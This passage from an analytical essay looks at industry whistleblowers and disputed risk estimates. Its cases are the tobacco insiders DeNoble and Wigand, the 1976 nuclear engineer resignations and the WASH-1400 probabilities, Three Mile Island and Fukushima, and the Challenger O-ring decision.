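Philip Morris denied suppressing anything. The company said in a statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994), that it had never sought an injunction, that DeNoble had published other nicotine research done at the company, and that he had once skipped its review process. Campbell added at the hearing that the paper did not conclude that nicotine is addictive and reported no physical dependence, and that other scientists had already shown nicotine to be a reinforcer.

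Much of this was right. DeNoble testified that he had found nicotine a "weak reinforcer", that the experiment was not designed to test for addiction, and that his rats behaved no differently when he took the nicotine away. At least three earlier publications had covered rats dosing themselves with nicotine. The Deseret News overstated the findings when it reported that Philip Morris's researchers had concluded that nicotine was addictive. It also quoted Jack Henningfield, a federal drug researcher, who said the paper's withdrawal set the field back at least six years, but Henningfield had trained alongside DeNoble and had seen the draft, and Campbell pointed out that he had cited the draft in a 1984 review.

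None of this explains why the company pulled a paper that it had approved and a journal had accepted. DeNoble's managers encouraged him to publish only one study, which found no withdrawal effects. In a 1983 memo, a supervisor called that result the "most important for PM and the industry". The company acted like the salesman in Milgrom's model, who reports the findings that favor his product and withholds the rest.

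A less famous result from the laboratory may have been bigger scientific news. Nicotine and acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, together reinforced lever-pressing more than expected from their separate effects. DeNoble testified that executives wanted to know the most reinforcing ratio, that the company gave acetaldehyde a code name, and that nobody had published the finding. He did not know whether Philip Morris ever used it in a cigarette.

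### Jeffrey Wigand's word, and what backed it

Jeffrey Wigand ran research at Brown & Williamson from 1989 until the company fired him in March 1993. He was the most senior of these insiders, but more of his account relied on his word. He gave it in a deposition for Mississippi's lawsuit and in an interview with *60 Minutes*. The deposition leaked in January 1996, and CBS then aired the interview, which it had shelved for fear that Brown & Williamson would sue it over Wigand's confidentiality agreement.

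Wigand's claim about coumarin was the easiest to check. Coumarin is a sweet flavouring that causes liver tumours in mice. Wigand said that Sandefur refused to take it out of a pipe tobacco because sales would suffer. According to company documents, the product contained coumarin until at least 1992. Smith conceded that the company had used it, but "in a manner that was entirely safe for humans", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*. Both sides therefore agreed that the company had used coumarin but disputed how dangerous it was. Wigand had overstated the danger. He had testified that the company put rat poison in pipe tobacco, and years later, under oath, he called this "scientifically incorrect", according to an unfriendly article, Legal Newsline's *Insider Wigand compensated generously as unpaid tobacco fact witness*.

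Wigand also said Brown & Williamson used ammonia compounds so that smokers' lungs would absorb nicotine faster, and the company's manual for leaf blenders described the process. His other charges had less supporting evidence. He said a company lawyer, Kendrick Wells, had cut 12 pages about safer cigarettes from the minutes of a scientific meeting, which Wells denied in testimony. He also said Sandefur had told him to stop talking about a safer cigarette, but lawyers for Sandefur and the company called his accounts of such conversations absolutely false. Outsiders without the original minutes or another witness had to decide whom to believe.

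Brown & Williamson attacked Wigand's character. It sent investigators across the country to look into his past, and its lawyers compiled the results into a summary that accused him of offences ranging from wife-beating to a false claim for $95.20 of dry cleaning. The *Wall Street Journal* examined the company's 500-page dossier and found that the evidence for many of the serious allegations was scanty or contradictory, and that the claim that he had pleaded guilty to shoplifting was demonstrably untrue. CBS had financial ties to Wigand, having paid him $12,000 to analyse documents from Philip Morris and later agreed to cover his losses in Brown & Williamson's lawsuit.

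A similar dossier on Merrell Williams would not have weakened Yeaman's memo as evidence. The closest thing Wigand had to such a document was a 43-page diary, which surfaced during the company's lawsuit. In 1991 he had written that he and his colleagues were "nothing but merchants of death", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lawyers Grill Whistle-Blower Over Diary* (1996). The entry is evidence that he didn't make up his objections after losing his job, but it doesn't prove what Sandefur said to him.

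### From the smoker's choice to the company's deceit

Cigarette companies had long defended themselves in court by arguing that smokers knew the risk and accepted it. Yeaman noted in 1963 that the industry had used this defence to win all but one of the cases that reached judgment. He expected the Surgeon General's report to strengthen the defence if packs carried a warning. But he also saw that it might fail if a jury felt that the smoker had been foolish but blamed the seller more for having "lulled" him.

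In 1980, an official at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, warned in a memo that the industry would lose its "free choice" defence if it ever admitted that cigarettes are addictive. SourceWatch describes the memo in *Untitled Tobacco Institute memo about addiction issue*.

The insiders' evidence weakened the claim that smokers make a free and informed choice. A smoker who got hooked at 16 has less of a choice at 40, and one who heard from the manufacturer that the science was unsettled chose with bad information. In the *60 Minutes* broadcast, Smith said of smokers, "It's their choice," while Florida's attorney general, Bob Butterworth, called the issue "pure and simple deceit".

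Company knowledge also mattered to regulators because the FDA could treat nicotine as a drug only if the manufacturers "intended" it to affect the body. In *Written Direct Testimony David Kessler*, Kessler (2004) recalled that when he was FDA commissioner, the agency's staff therefore had to collect evidence of intent. Even careful counts of lung cancers could not provide that evidence.

The US government sued the main manufacturers in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. The trial lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had defrauded smokers by falsely denying, among other things, that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive. In her introduction, reprinted in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), she wrote that they had known many of the facts for at least 50 years.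 She banned terms such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, but an earlier appeal ruling prevented her from making them hand over past profits.

Judge Kessler found insufficient evidence for one of the government's claims, that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. Wigand and DeNoble had both made similar complaints.

The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her ruling in 2009. The companies argued that their denials could not have mattered because the public already knew that smoking was dangerous. The judges answered that a denial mattered if a reasonable buyer would think its subject important, even if the buyer would not have believed it. On secondhand smoke, the companies said they had offered honest opinions while scientists still disagreed, in effect asking the court to treat the case as a dispute about risk. The judges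 called this irrelevant because the finding of fraud rested on what the companies themselves knew. In 1980, for instance, a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper on lung damage in nonsmokers and judged it excellent work that could be "very damaging" to the industry.

Proving what particular people knew was harder. The judges doubted that a court could establish fraud by adding up the knowledge of different employees, and looked for executives who had known their statements were false. Joseph Cullman, president of Philip Morris, denied on television in 1971 that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, two years after his own research chief had told him otherwise. Usually, though, Judge Kessler had inferred knowledge from an executive's seniority and from how widely the research had circulated. She also had testimony from William Farone, who had spent 18 years at Philip Morris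 and said he never met a scientist there who denied that smoking causes disease. She excluded six instances of testimony to Congress, reasoning that the law protects attempts to influence the government, and relied on material such as press releases, advertisements and letters.

R.J. Reynolds (2010) asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, arguing again that the companies had stated opinions in ongoing scientific disputes and that nobody had shown that any individual said something he believed was false. The Court declined to hear the case.

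### How much the disclosures changed

Other pressures on the industry were growing at the same time. In February 1994, before Waxman released DeNoble's paper, ABC News accused the companies of boosting nicotine. By early 1996 several states were suing, the FDA was trying to regulate nicotine, another agency had proposed banning smoking in all workplaces, and a grand jury was investigating the executives' testimony. These pressures built on decades of epidemiology, at a time when smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year.

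The insiders didn't start most of these efforts, and in several cases the people behind them sought out the insiders. FDA investigators contacted DeNoble in February 1994, and he told them he was bound by a secrecy agreement. Investigators from Washington also approached Wigand that spring. DeNoble's evidence needed a powerful backer, and his history is the nearest thing here to a controlled comparison. He had the same results in 1986 as in 1994, but in 1986 he had no congressman behind him, and a lawyer's letter was enough to stop him.

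Many of the companies' secrets might also have come out without Williams or Wigand. In its own lawsuit, Minnesota used a 1963 memo in which a Brown & Williamson researcher discussed how to vary nicotine to win customers, according to Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II*. But company lawyers fought to keep such files closed, often with claims of attorney-client privilege that Judge Kessler called baseless. The leaked papers probably helped other lawyers work out what to ask for. They may have brought the fraud case forward by some years, though this record doesn't show how many.

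The best argument that inside evidence mattered is that the law required proof that the companies knew their statements were false, which no study of smokers' lungs could provide. But this argument applies equally to files that a court forces a company to hand over. It also doesn't cover the state lawsuits, where the plaintiffs were states trying to recover their medical spending rather than smokers. The old defence that smokers had chosen to smoke was weak against a state, with or without Yeaman's memo.

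The disclosures' effect on public opinion is even harder to determine. A clean test would show the documents to some juries or viewers and not to others, as researchers can do with anti-smoking advertisements about industry deceit. The tobacco case also lacks an insider who offered only a judgment about an uncertain danger. Scientists had settled the main question decades before Wigand appeared on television, so his viewers never had to choose between his estimate of the risk and his employer's.

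Much of the papers' impact also came from the companies' denials. If Brown & Williamson had taken Yeaman's advice in 1963 and printed a warning on every pack, his memo would have embarrassed the company far less. A similar memo might do little harm to an AI company that already publicly admits its technology could be catastrophic.

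## Nuclear engineers who disputed the odds

Four American nuclear engineers resigned in early 1976 and said publicly that reactors were too dangerous. No accident at an American commercial reactor had killed a member of the public, so they were arguing about how likely a disaster was. The tobacco insiders, by contrast, had described a product that was already killing hundreds of thousands of people a year.

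Robert Pollard was the first to come forward. At the NRC, the federal reactor regulator, he coordinated the safety review of Indian Point 3, a reactor north of New York City. He handed in his resignation on 13 January. A few minutes later, Mike Wallace of CBS put his allegations to the agency's chairman on camera, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Investigates Employee's Allegations* (1976). Pollard said he could not "in conscience remain silent" about the perils of nuclear power, the CSIT Newsletter's *News, notes, & comment* (1976) reported.

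Three managers at General Electric (GE) in San Jose, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, followed on 2 February. All three had worked on controls or safety equipment for the boiling-water reactors GE designed. They left to campaign for a California ballot measure that would have restricted new reactors. Time's *The San Jose Three* reported that nobody doubted their sincerity, but that all three belonged to a foundation whose classes, Bridenbaugh admitted, might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards. In December they had decided to quit, and they then planned the announcement with a fellow member who ran an anti-nuclear campaign. They said they had told their superiors about their doubts, but a GE spokesman said they had never raised "any broad concern".

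These details matter because much of the warning rested on the engineers' judgment, and because three people who decide together provide little more evidence than one person deciding alone.

### Defects that an inspector could look for

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976) is the 1,797-page record of the hearings that followed. Much of the argument was about particular valves, cables and nozzles, and on these points the engineers made claims that other people could check.

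One of Pollard's clearest complaints concerned the containment, the thick shell that is supposed to hold radioactive material in after an accident. Pipes that pass through it need valves that close. The NRC's rules required one of four valve arrangements, unless somebody could show that another was acceptable. In *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process*, Pollard (1976) wrote that many pipes at Indian Point 3 had none of the four, and that some valves depended on an operator to close them. He said that the agency's containment experts already knew this when he questioned them, and that they told him other licensed plants were no different and it was too late to change the design. In its published evaluation, the agency said that the design met the "intent" of the rules.

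This looks a lot like a broken undertaking, because anyone could compare the valves with the rule. Pollard also alleged concealment, writing that the evaluation discussed only the parts of the system that weren't a problem and so gave "a more favorable picture" than the design deserved. The public and the licensing boards relied on that evaluation.

His complaint about wiring had a longer history. Reactors have duplicate safety systems, but the duplicates are of little use if one fire can burn the cables to both. Pollard objected to the single cable tunnel at Indian Point 2, among other places where duplicate equipment sat close together. He quoted an agency document recording that a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of outside experts that advises the NRC, had been "appalled" by the plant's electrical systems in 1970. In *Response to Questions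 Regarding ACRS Testimony*, the committee's chairman, Moeller (1976), replied that its minutes did not contain the word. He conceded that the members had not been satisfied with the electrical design, but said that the owner had then made several changes to make it acceptable. Both accounts could be true. Nobody can tell from the minutes whether the changes went far enough, because that is a question about risk.

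The GE engineers' complaint about core sprays shows how a checkable fact can lead to a dispute about its importance. Sprays above the core of a boiling-water reactor are meant to wet the hot fuel if a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The engineers said that GE had measured the spray pattern only in cold tests, and that European experiments suggested steam could keep the water from reaching the fuel.

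Pat Marriott, who managed GE's analysis of emergency cooling, answered them at a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1976). He agreed that GE measured the overall pattern in air at room temperature, but said the company also tested single nozzles in steam. After a Swedish manufacturer found in 1974 that steam could change the shape of the spray, GE tried its own nozzles and found that the cone of water narrowed noticeably with some and hardly at all with others. It also rebuilt one of its spray rings with much narrower cones, and the pattern held up fairly well because each fuel bundle gets water from many nozzles. Marriott added that in all but the earliest reactors, water rising from below would prevent a meltdown even if the sprays cooled nothing.

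So the engineers were right about the cold tests, and GE may well have been right that the problem was small, although it was still planning some of the experiments that would show this. The safeguards committee, the country's main panel of independent reactor experts, hadn't known about the Swedish results or GE's own. Moeller reported that the committee had never received the minutes of a September 1974 discussion between GE and the NRC's staff. That seems more like a clerical failure than a plot, but it meant the committee learned about the spray tests through someone's resignation.

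Some of the engineers' other claims were weaker. They blamed vibration for leaking seals on instruments inside the core. A GE manager, Ron Engel, told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the seals also leaked in models without significant vibration, and that radiation had made them brittle. Engel agreed that pipes that distribute water inside the reactor had cracked in six of the twenty plants GE had inspected, but said none had broken up. As with the sprays, both sides agreed that the defect existed but disagreed about how much it mattered.

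### Operators, simulators and control rooms

The four engineers also worried about operator error. At Indian Point 3, water collecting in the containment after an accident could submerge the motors of some safety valves. The owner proposed raising a few of the motors and relying on new operating procedures for the rest. Pollard asked whether anyone had properly retrained the operators, and whether it was wise to use people trained on Unit 2 to run Unit 3, which now differed substantially.

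When Congress asked which of the engineers' concerns were new to the safeguards committee, Moeller listed six. Two were about human error: the need to update training simulators, and the idea of giving every plant a standard control room. The NRC's staff hadn't told the committee about the simulators because they had already considered them and found them "not to be a problem". That judgment looked much worse three years later, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

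### "Not new"

GE and the regulator both mainly argued that the engineers had revealed nothing new. Gail Ross, who managed licensing for GE's operating plants, told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the effort to discredit the industry had not produced "a single new issue". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1976) wrote to a congressman that Pollard's items "are not new", that a special task group had re-examined them all, and that each had received adequate consideration. It said the same about the GE engineers' concerns.

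This is a good answer to the accusation that GE had hidden defects from its regulator, but a poor one to the claim that reactors are too dangerous, because a crack is no safer when the NRC knows about it. The answer also depends on what the agency meant when it called an issue closed. In April 1976, the safeguards committee explained in a letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1976) that it had marked some items "resolved" in an administrative sense, although technical work remained. Two decades later, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, reported that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years.

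Moeller gave Congress a more useful account of the disagreement. He sorted unresolved problems into five classes of rising seriousness. He wrote that a plant could safely have many minor problems but only a few that might lead to a serious, though unlikely, accident, because the cumulative effect of more would be unacceptable. Deciding how many were too many depended mainly on "engineering judgment". The resigning engineers considered much the same problems as the NRC's staff but judged their combined risk differently.

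Their conclusions went well beyond the list. In a resignation letter that a student newspaper reprinted as *Gregory Minor* (1976), Minor wrote, "We cannot prevent major accidents or acts of sabotage", and objected to nuclear weapons and to leaving radioactive waste for thousands of generations. He gave no probabilities. Pollard thought "sheer good luck" was the only basis for concluding that a shared failure at Indian Point would not cause a very serious accident.

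Charles Luce, chairman of the company that built Indian Point, replied that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public, according to Time's *Weighing the Evidence*. That was weak evidence, because even a fairly dangerous plant would probably have run that long without a disaster. GE officials pointed out that hundreds of people in the industry believed reactors could operate safely, Time reported. This was better evidence, because those people knew the technology. But they also earned their living from it, and nobody had polled them anonymously.

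### How the official estimate worked

In October 1975 the regulator published the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, by a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The study put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors running, that meant about one core melt every 200 years. According to the study, most melts would do little harm outside the plant. Its executive summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

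No commercial reactor had ever suffered the kind of catastrophe the study covered, so Rasmussen's team couldn't count past cases. They built the estimate from the failures of ordinary parts, using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a problem such as a broken pipe and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. The chance of reaching the end of a branch is the frequency of the broken pipe multiplied by the chances of the failures along the way. The analyst gets those chances from a fault tree, which starts with the failure of a system and works backwards through the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. If two parts must both fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, and if either failure is enough, roughly adds them.

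Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the plant has two emergency pumps, and each pump fails to start one time in 100. The core melts only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and the plant has a core melt once in 10 million reactor-years:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Now suppose that one time in 1,000, something disables every pump at once, such as a fire in the tunnel that carries all their cables. The chance of losing both pumps is then about 0.001 + 0.0001, or 0.0011, which is eleven times the original figure. Adding a third pump would barely reduce it.

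| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 910 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

With three pumps, an analyst who forgot about the tunnel would be wrong by a factor of 1,000, even if the data on the pumps were perfect. Pollard's complaint about cables was therefore more serious than it may sound. There had also been a recent example. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that burned through many of the cables to one reactor's emergency cooling systems. Minor told Time that he was "shaken" by the fire because "I thought we had built in overkill."

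Rasmussen's team tried to allow for shared causes. When they lacked data, they often took a middle value, the geometric mean, between the probabilities for full independence and complete dependence. For the two pumps, those are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so the middle value is 1 in 1,000. That is nearly right in this example, but only because the fire happens to be that likely. If the shared cause occurred one time in 200, the true chance would be about five times higher, but the formula would still give 1 in 1,000.

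Other experts doubted the numbers at the time. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) described a study that found engineers had no well-quantified understanding of reactor safety systems, because they had so little experience operating them. In June 1976 Morris Udall, who chaired a House subcommittee on energy, sent the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a list of questions about WASH-1400. In December the committee told him that it was still evaluating the study.

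The NRC appointed a separate review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist, which reported in September 1978. The group wanted the agency to make more use of event trees and fault trees, but it criticised the study's data, statistics and treatment of shared causes of failure. It couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the uncertainty was "greatly understated". It also thought the executive summary was a poor guide to the study. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall estimate of risk reliable.

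Lewis's findings only partly supported the engineers who resigned. He had shown that the official confidence was unjustified, but not that reactors were too dangerous, and an uncertain estimate can overstate the risk. His findings did remove the best reason for dismissing the engineers, because the regulator could no longer cite a trustworthy number that contradicted them.

### What officials and GE had kept to themselves

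Even a correct figure for core melts would not have settled how dangerous reactors were to the public, because a containment that holds can limit a melt to an expensive industrial accident. According to Moeller, the safeguards committee thought new reactors should aim for less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident with serious public consequences. If the chance of a core melt is 1 in 20,000 per year, the containment and other protections would have to prevent serious harm in at least 49 out of 50 melts to meet that goal.

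In GE's containments, steam from a broken pipe would rush down into a large pool of water and condense, so the building around the reactor could be smaller and weaker than one that had to hold all the steam. But steam that gets past the pool can quickly build up more pressure than the building can withstand.

In September 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, argued in an internal memo that this design's safety disadvantages outweighed the savings. He recommended that the agency discourage such containments and, after a date to be decided, stop accepting them in applications for new plants. Joseph Hendrie, a senior official in charge of technical reviews, replied within days. He called a ban attractive in some ways, because ordinary containments had "brute simplicity". But he wrote that the whole field, including the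 safeguards committee, had accepted the design, and that reversing that policy "could well be the end of nuclear power".

The agency kept the exchange internal, so it counts as a hidden estimate. It became public only in 1978, when Hendrie was chairman of the NRC. By itself, Hanauer's memo is only moderate evidence that the containments were unsafe, since a large agency usually has somebody who dislikes any given design. Hendrie's reply is more revealing, because he considered what a ban would do to the industry when he was supposed to be judging safety. But he didn't write that the containments were dangerous, and the wide acceptance he mentioned was partly an honest technical consensus.

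Bridenbaugh and his colleagues don't seem to have relied on the memo, which came out two years after they resigned. Their own work had led them to a related worry. GE's tests for a newer containment had shown that steam and air rushing into the pool could push on the structure in ways that the designers of the older ones had not fully allowed for. Bridenbaugh had managed the industry's review of the problem. GE's Bert Sobon confirmed to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the company was re-examining the older designs for these "so-called new loading conditions". He said the plants had large safety margins and could run during the review, with a change in operating pressure to increase the margin. He didn't mention that a senior regulator had once wanted to phase out the whole approach. If Hanauer's memo had been public in 1976, the three engineers, who had quit and were campaigning,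 would have had some support from inside the government.

In 1975 a GE task force under Charles Reed, a senior vice president, finished a long internal study of the company's reactors, known as the Reed Report. Bridenbaugh, Hubbard and Minor implied in their testimony that it contained safety problems GE had not disclosed. Reed told the committee that it was a highly technical study and read out its stated objective. GE let some NRC staff read the report but kept it out of the public record, and in 1978 it gave the agency an account of 27 safety-related items in it. Newspapers reported the contents only in 1987, after utilities had sued GE over a troubled plant in Ohio.

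The report was largely about making GE's reactors more reliable and easier to sell, and it frankly described weaknesses in their design and testing. When the NRC reviewed it again in 1987, it found no reason to shut down or restrict any GE reactor. The engineers' suspicion was therefore partly right, because GE was keeping an unflattering study from the public, though the secrecy probably hurt GE more than the contents did. The engineers could usefully tell Congress what to ask for, but they seem to have built their own case on things they had seen at work.

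### What Three Mile Island settled

On 28 March 1979, about ten weeks after the NRC disowned its risk estimate, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve stuck open. An indicator light led the operators to think the valve was shut. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although nobody knew this until workers got cameras inside years later.

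The accident strongly supported what the four engineers had said about human error. The simulator on which the operators trained could not reproduce the conditions they faced that morning, and the NRC's staff had found this kind of equipment "not to be a problem". The accident gave much less support to the engineers' lists of defects. Another company had built the reactor to a different design, and neither GE's core sprays nor Indian Point's cables were involved.

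The accident also contradicted the more frightening forecasts. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer who served on the presidential commission that investigated it, argued in his *Supplemental Views* that the safety equipment had worked, that the containment had protected the public, and that the accident would have been minor without the operators' mistakes. The radiation that escaped would have a negligible effect on anybody's health. This is a fair defence of the hardware, but a design that leads operators to turn off the cooling is flawed. Defenders of WASH-1400 could also point out that the study had identified small leaks and human error as major causes of core melts.

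The accident is better evidence about the odds than years without one, but a single event isn't enough to determine the probability. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by March 1979 and about 5,000 by late 2026, with no other core melt. The table compares three possible core-melt rates and, for simplicity, treats each as constant.

| Assumed rate of core melts per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in the first 400 reactor-years | Chance of exactly one in 5,000 reactor-years |
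|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 2% | 19% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 8% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 3% |

In 1979, an outsider who had considered the official figure of 1 in 20,000 and a figure of 1 in 1,000 equally likely should have come to favour 1 in 1,000 by about 17 to 1. Nearly half a century later, the full record favours 1 in 20,000 over 1 in 1,000 by about 6 to 1, but favours 1 in 5,000 over 1 in 20,000 by about 2 to 1. WASH-1400 gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction, so 1 in 5,000 falls within its range.

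The assumption of a constant rate is also false. After Three Mile Island, the NRC and the industry changed training, control rooms and equipment, so the later record comes from safer plants than the ones Pollard complained about. Some of the credit for the good record may belong to the people who said the plants weren't safe enough, though we can't know how the plants would have performed in the 1980s without those changes.

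In March 2011 a tsunami flooded emergency power equipment at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. An analyst who treated the meltdowns as independent would have multiplied three tiny probabilities and concluded that all three would practically never happen together. All three reactors had the early GE containment that Bridenbaugh had worked on, and radioactive material and hydrogen escaped from the containments. In Good Morning America's *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011), Bridenbaugh said that even after modifications the type was "still a little more susceptible" to an accident that breached the containment. But in 1976 he had worried mainly about the forces from a sudden pipe break, whereas the Fukushima containments failed after a long loss of power and cooling. Hanauer's more general objection, that a small containment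 leaves less margin when something goes wrong, fits the accident better.

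## Challenger: a disputed judgment that became a story of withheld warnings

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA that it would be too cold to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. Like the nuclear engineers, the Thiokol engineers were arguing about how likely an accident was. But the public heard about the argument only after the accident, when it sounded much more like a story about hidden facts.

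### The evidence against a cold launch

Thiokol built each booster from steel segments and sealed each joint between segments with two rubber O-rings. The rings were not meant to touch hot gas. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. In December 1982 NASA put the joint in its most serious risk category, which covered parts that had no reliable backup and could destroy the shuttle if they failed.

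Cold made the problem worse. At ignition, pressure bent the joint and widened the gap, and the rings had to spring out and fill it within a fraction of a second. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said using a cold, hard ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its booster joints at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Boisjoly helped inspect the recovered boosters and found that gas had blown past the main O-ring in two joints, turning the grease behind it jet black. He wrote in *Telecon Meeting* that the memory of this inspection drove him to oppose the *Challenger* launch. Thiokol then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart to mimic the movement of a joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't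 regained contact after ten minutes.

In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Bob Lund, that a seal failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company set up a task force, which made slow progress. Another engineer, Bob Ebeling, began an October report on its delays with the word "HELP!"

### The teleconference

Ebeling called his colleagues together on the afternoon of 27 January, after hearing that the temperature would fall far below freezing overnight. At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol's engineers in Utah began presenting their charts by telephone to NASA officials at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Lund gave their conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

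George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, though he also said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, argued that the data did not change the reasons for expecting the joint to seal. Mulloy said he also complained, perhaps only to people in the room with him, that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

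Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, at first backed his engineers. At about 10:30 he asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager made the decision without the engineers.

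At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly said he was so upset that he didn't remember hearing the question.

Soon afterwards Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought his own level had dealt with them. At 5 a.m. he told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and resolved it. Lucas was outside the formal chain for launch decisions and didn't pass this on. Aldrich and the launch director later said that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections, as did Jesse Moore, the most senior official in the chain.

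### Why the engineers lost the argument

When people on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. The 53°F limit was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and nobody had calculated that the seals would fail below it. Somebody pointed out that gas had blown past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the 53°F flight had much more soot, and blacker soot, but he was comparing only two flights. Mulloy could cite two laboratory tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, although neither used a real joint.

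Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, understood that the motor was qualified only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F, so he couldn't see how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, whatever it thought of the 53°F limit. If he was right, launching would break a commitment to stay within the qualified range. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine" because that much propellant would barely cool in a few hours of extreme cold. But he made this argument to the officials in Florida while his colleagues in Utah were off the line.

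The engineers also faced an unusual burden of proof. Normally Thiokol had to convince NASA that a booster was ready to fly. That night, Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and they couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that any proof the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong, since five of the joints held. Boisjoly agreed, saying he had worried that cold made failure more likely, which is much harder to prove from a handful of flights.

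### The missing flights

The engineers had better evidence than they used. Cherry's *‘Challenger’* reprints the introduction to a 1989 paper in which the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the launch data. A plot discussed that night showed only the seven flights with damage to O-rings in the type of joint that later failed on *Challenger*. The coldest flight had three damaged rings, one at 75°F had two, and the five in between had one each. The points made a rough U shape, so people concluded that temperature had no clear effect. They had left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights contained no information about the effect of temperature.

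| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53°F to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

The table leaves out one warm flight whose boosters sank. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the other 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the cutoff for the coldest flights was chosen after looking at the data.

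A change in the leak test could also explain some of the damage. From early 1984 Thiokol tested these joints with higher air pressure, which blew holes in the putty protecting the rings, and all four cold launches came after that. But among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage, compared with only two of the 11 warm ones.

Dalal and his colleagues estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure in these joints was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature forecast for the launch, and at least 2% at 60°F. These estimates required a long extrapolation, since no shuttle had launched below 53°F. Even so, a 13% chance of killing the crew was a strong reason to wait for a warmer day, but it was far from proof that the seals would fail, which the engineers thought NASA wanted.

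### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The disagreement about risk went well beyond the seals. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

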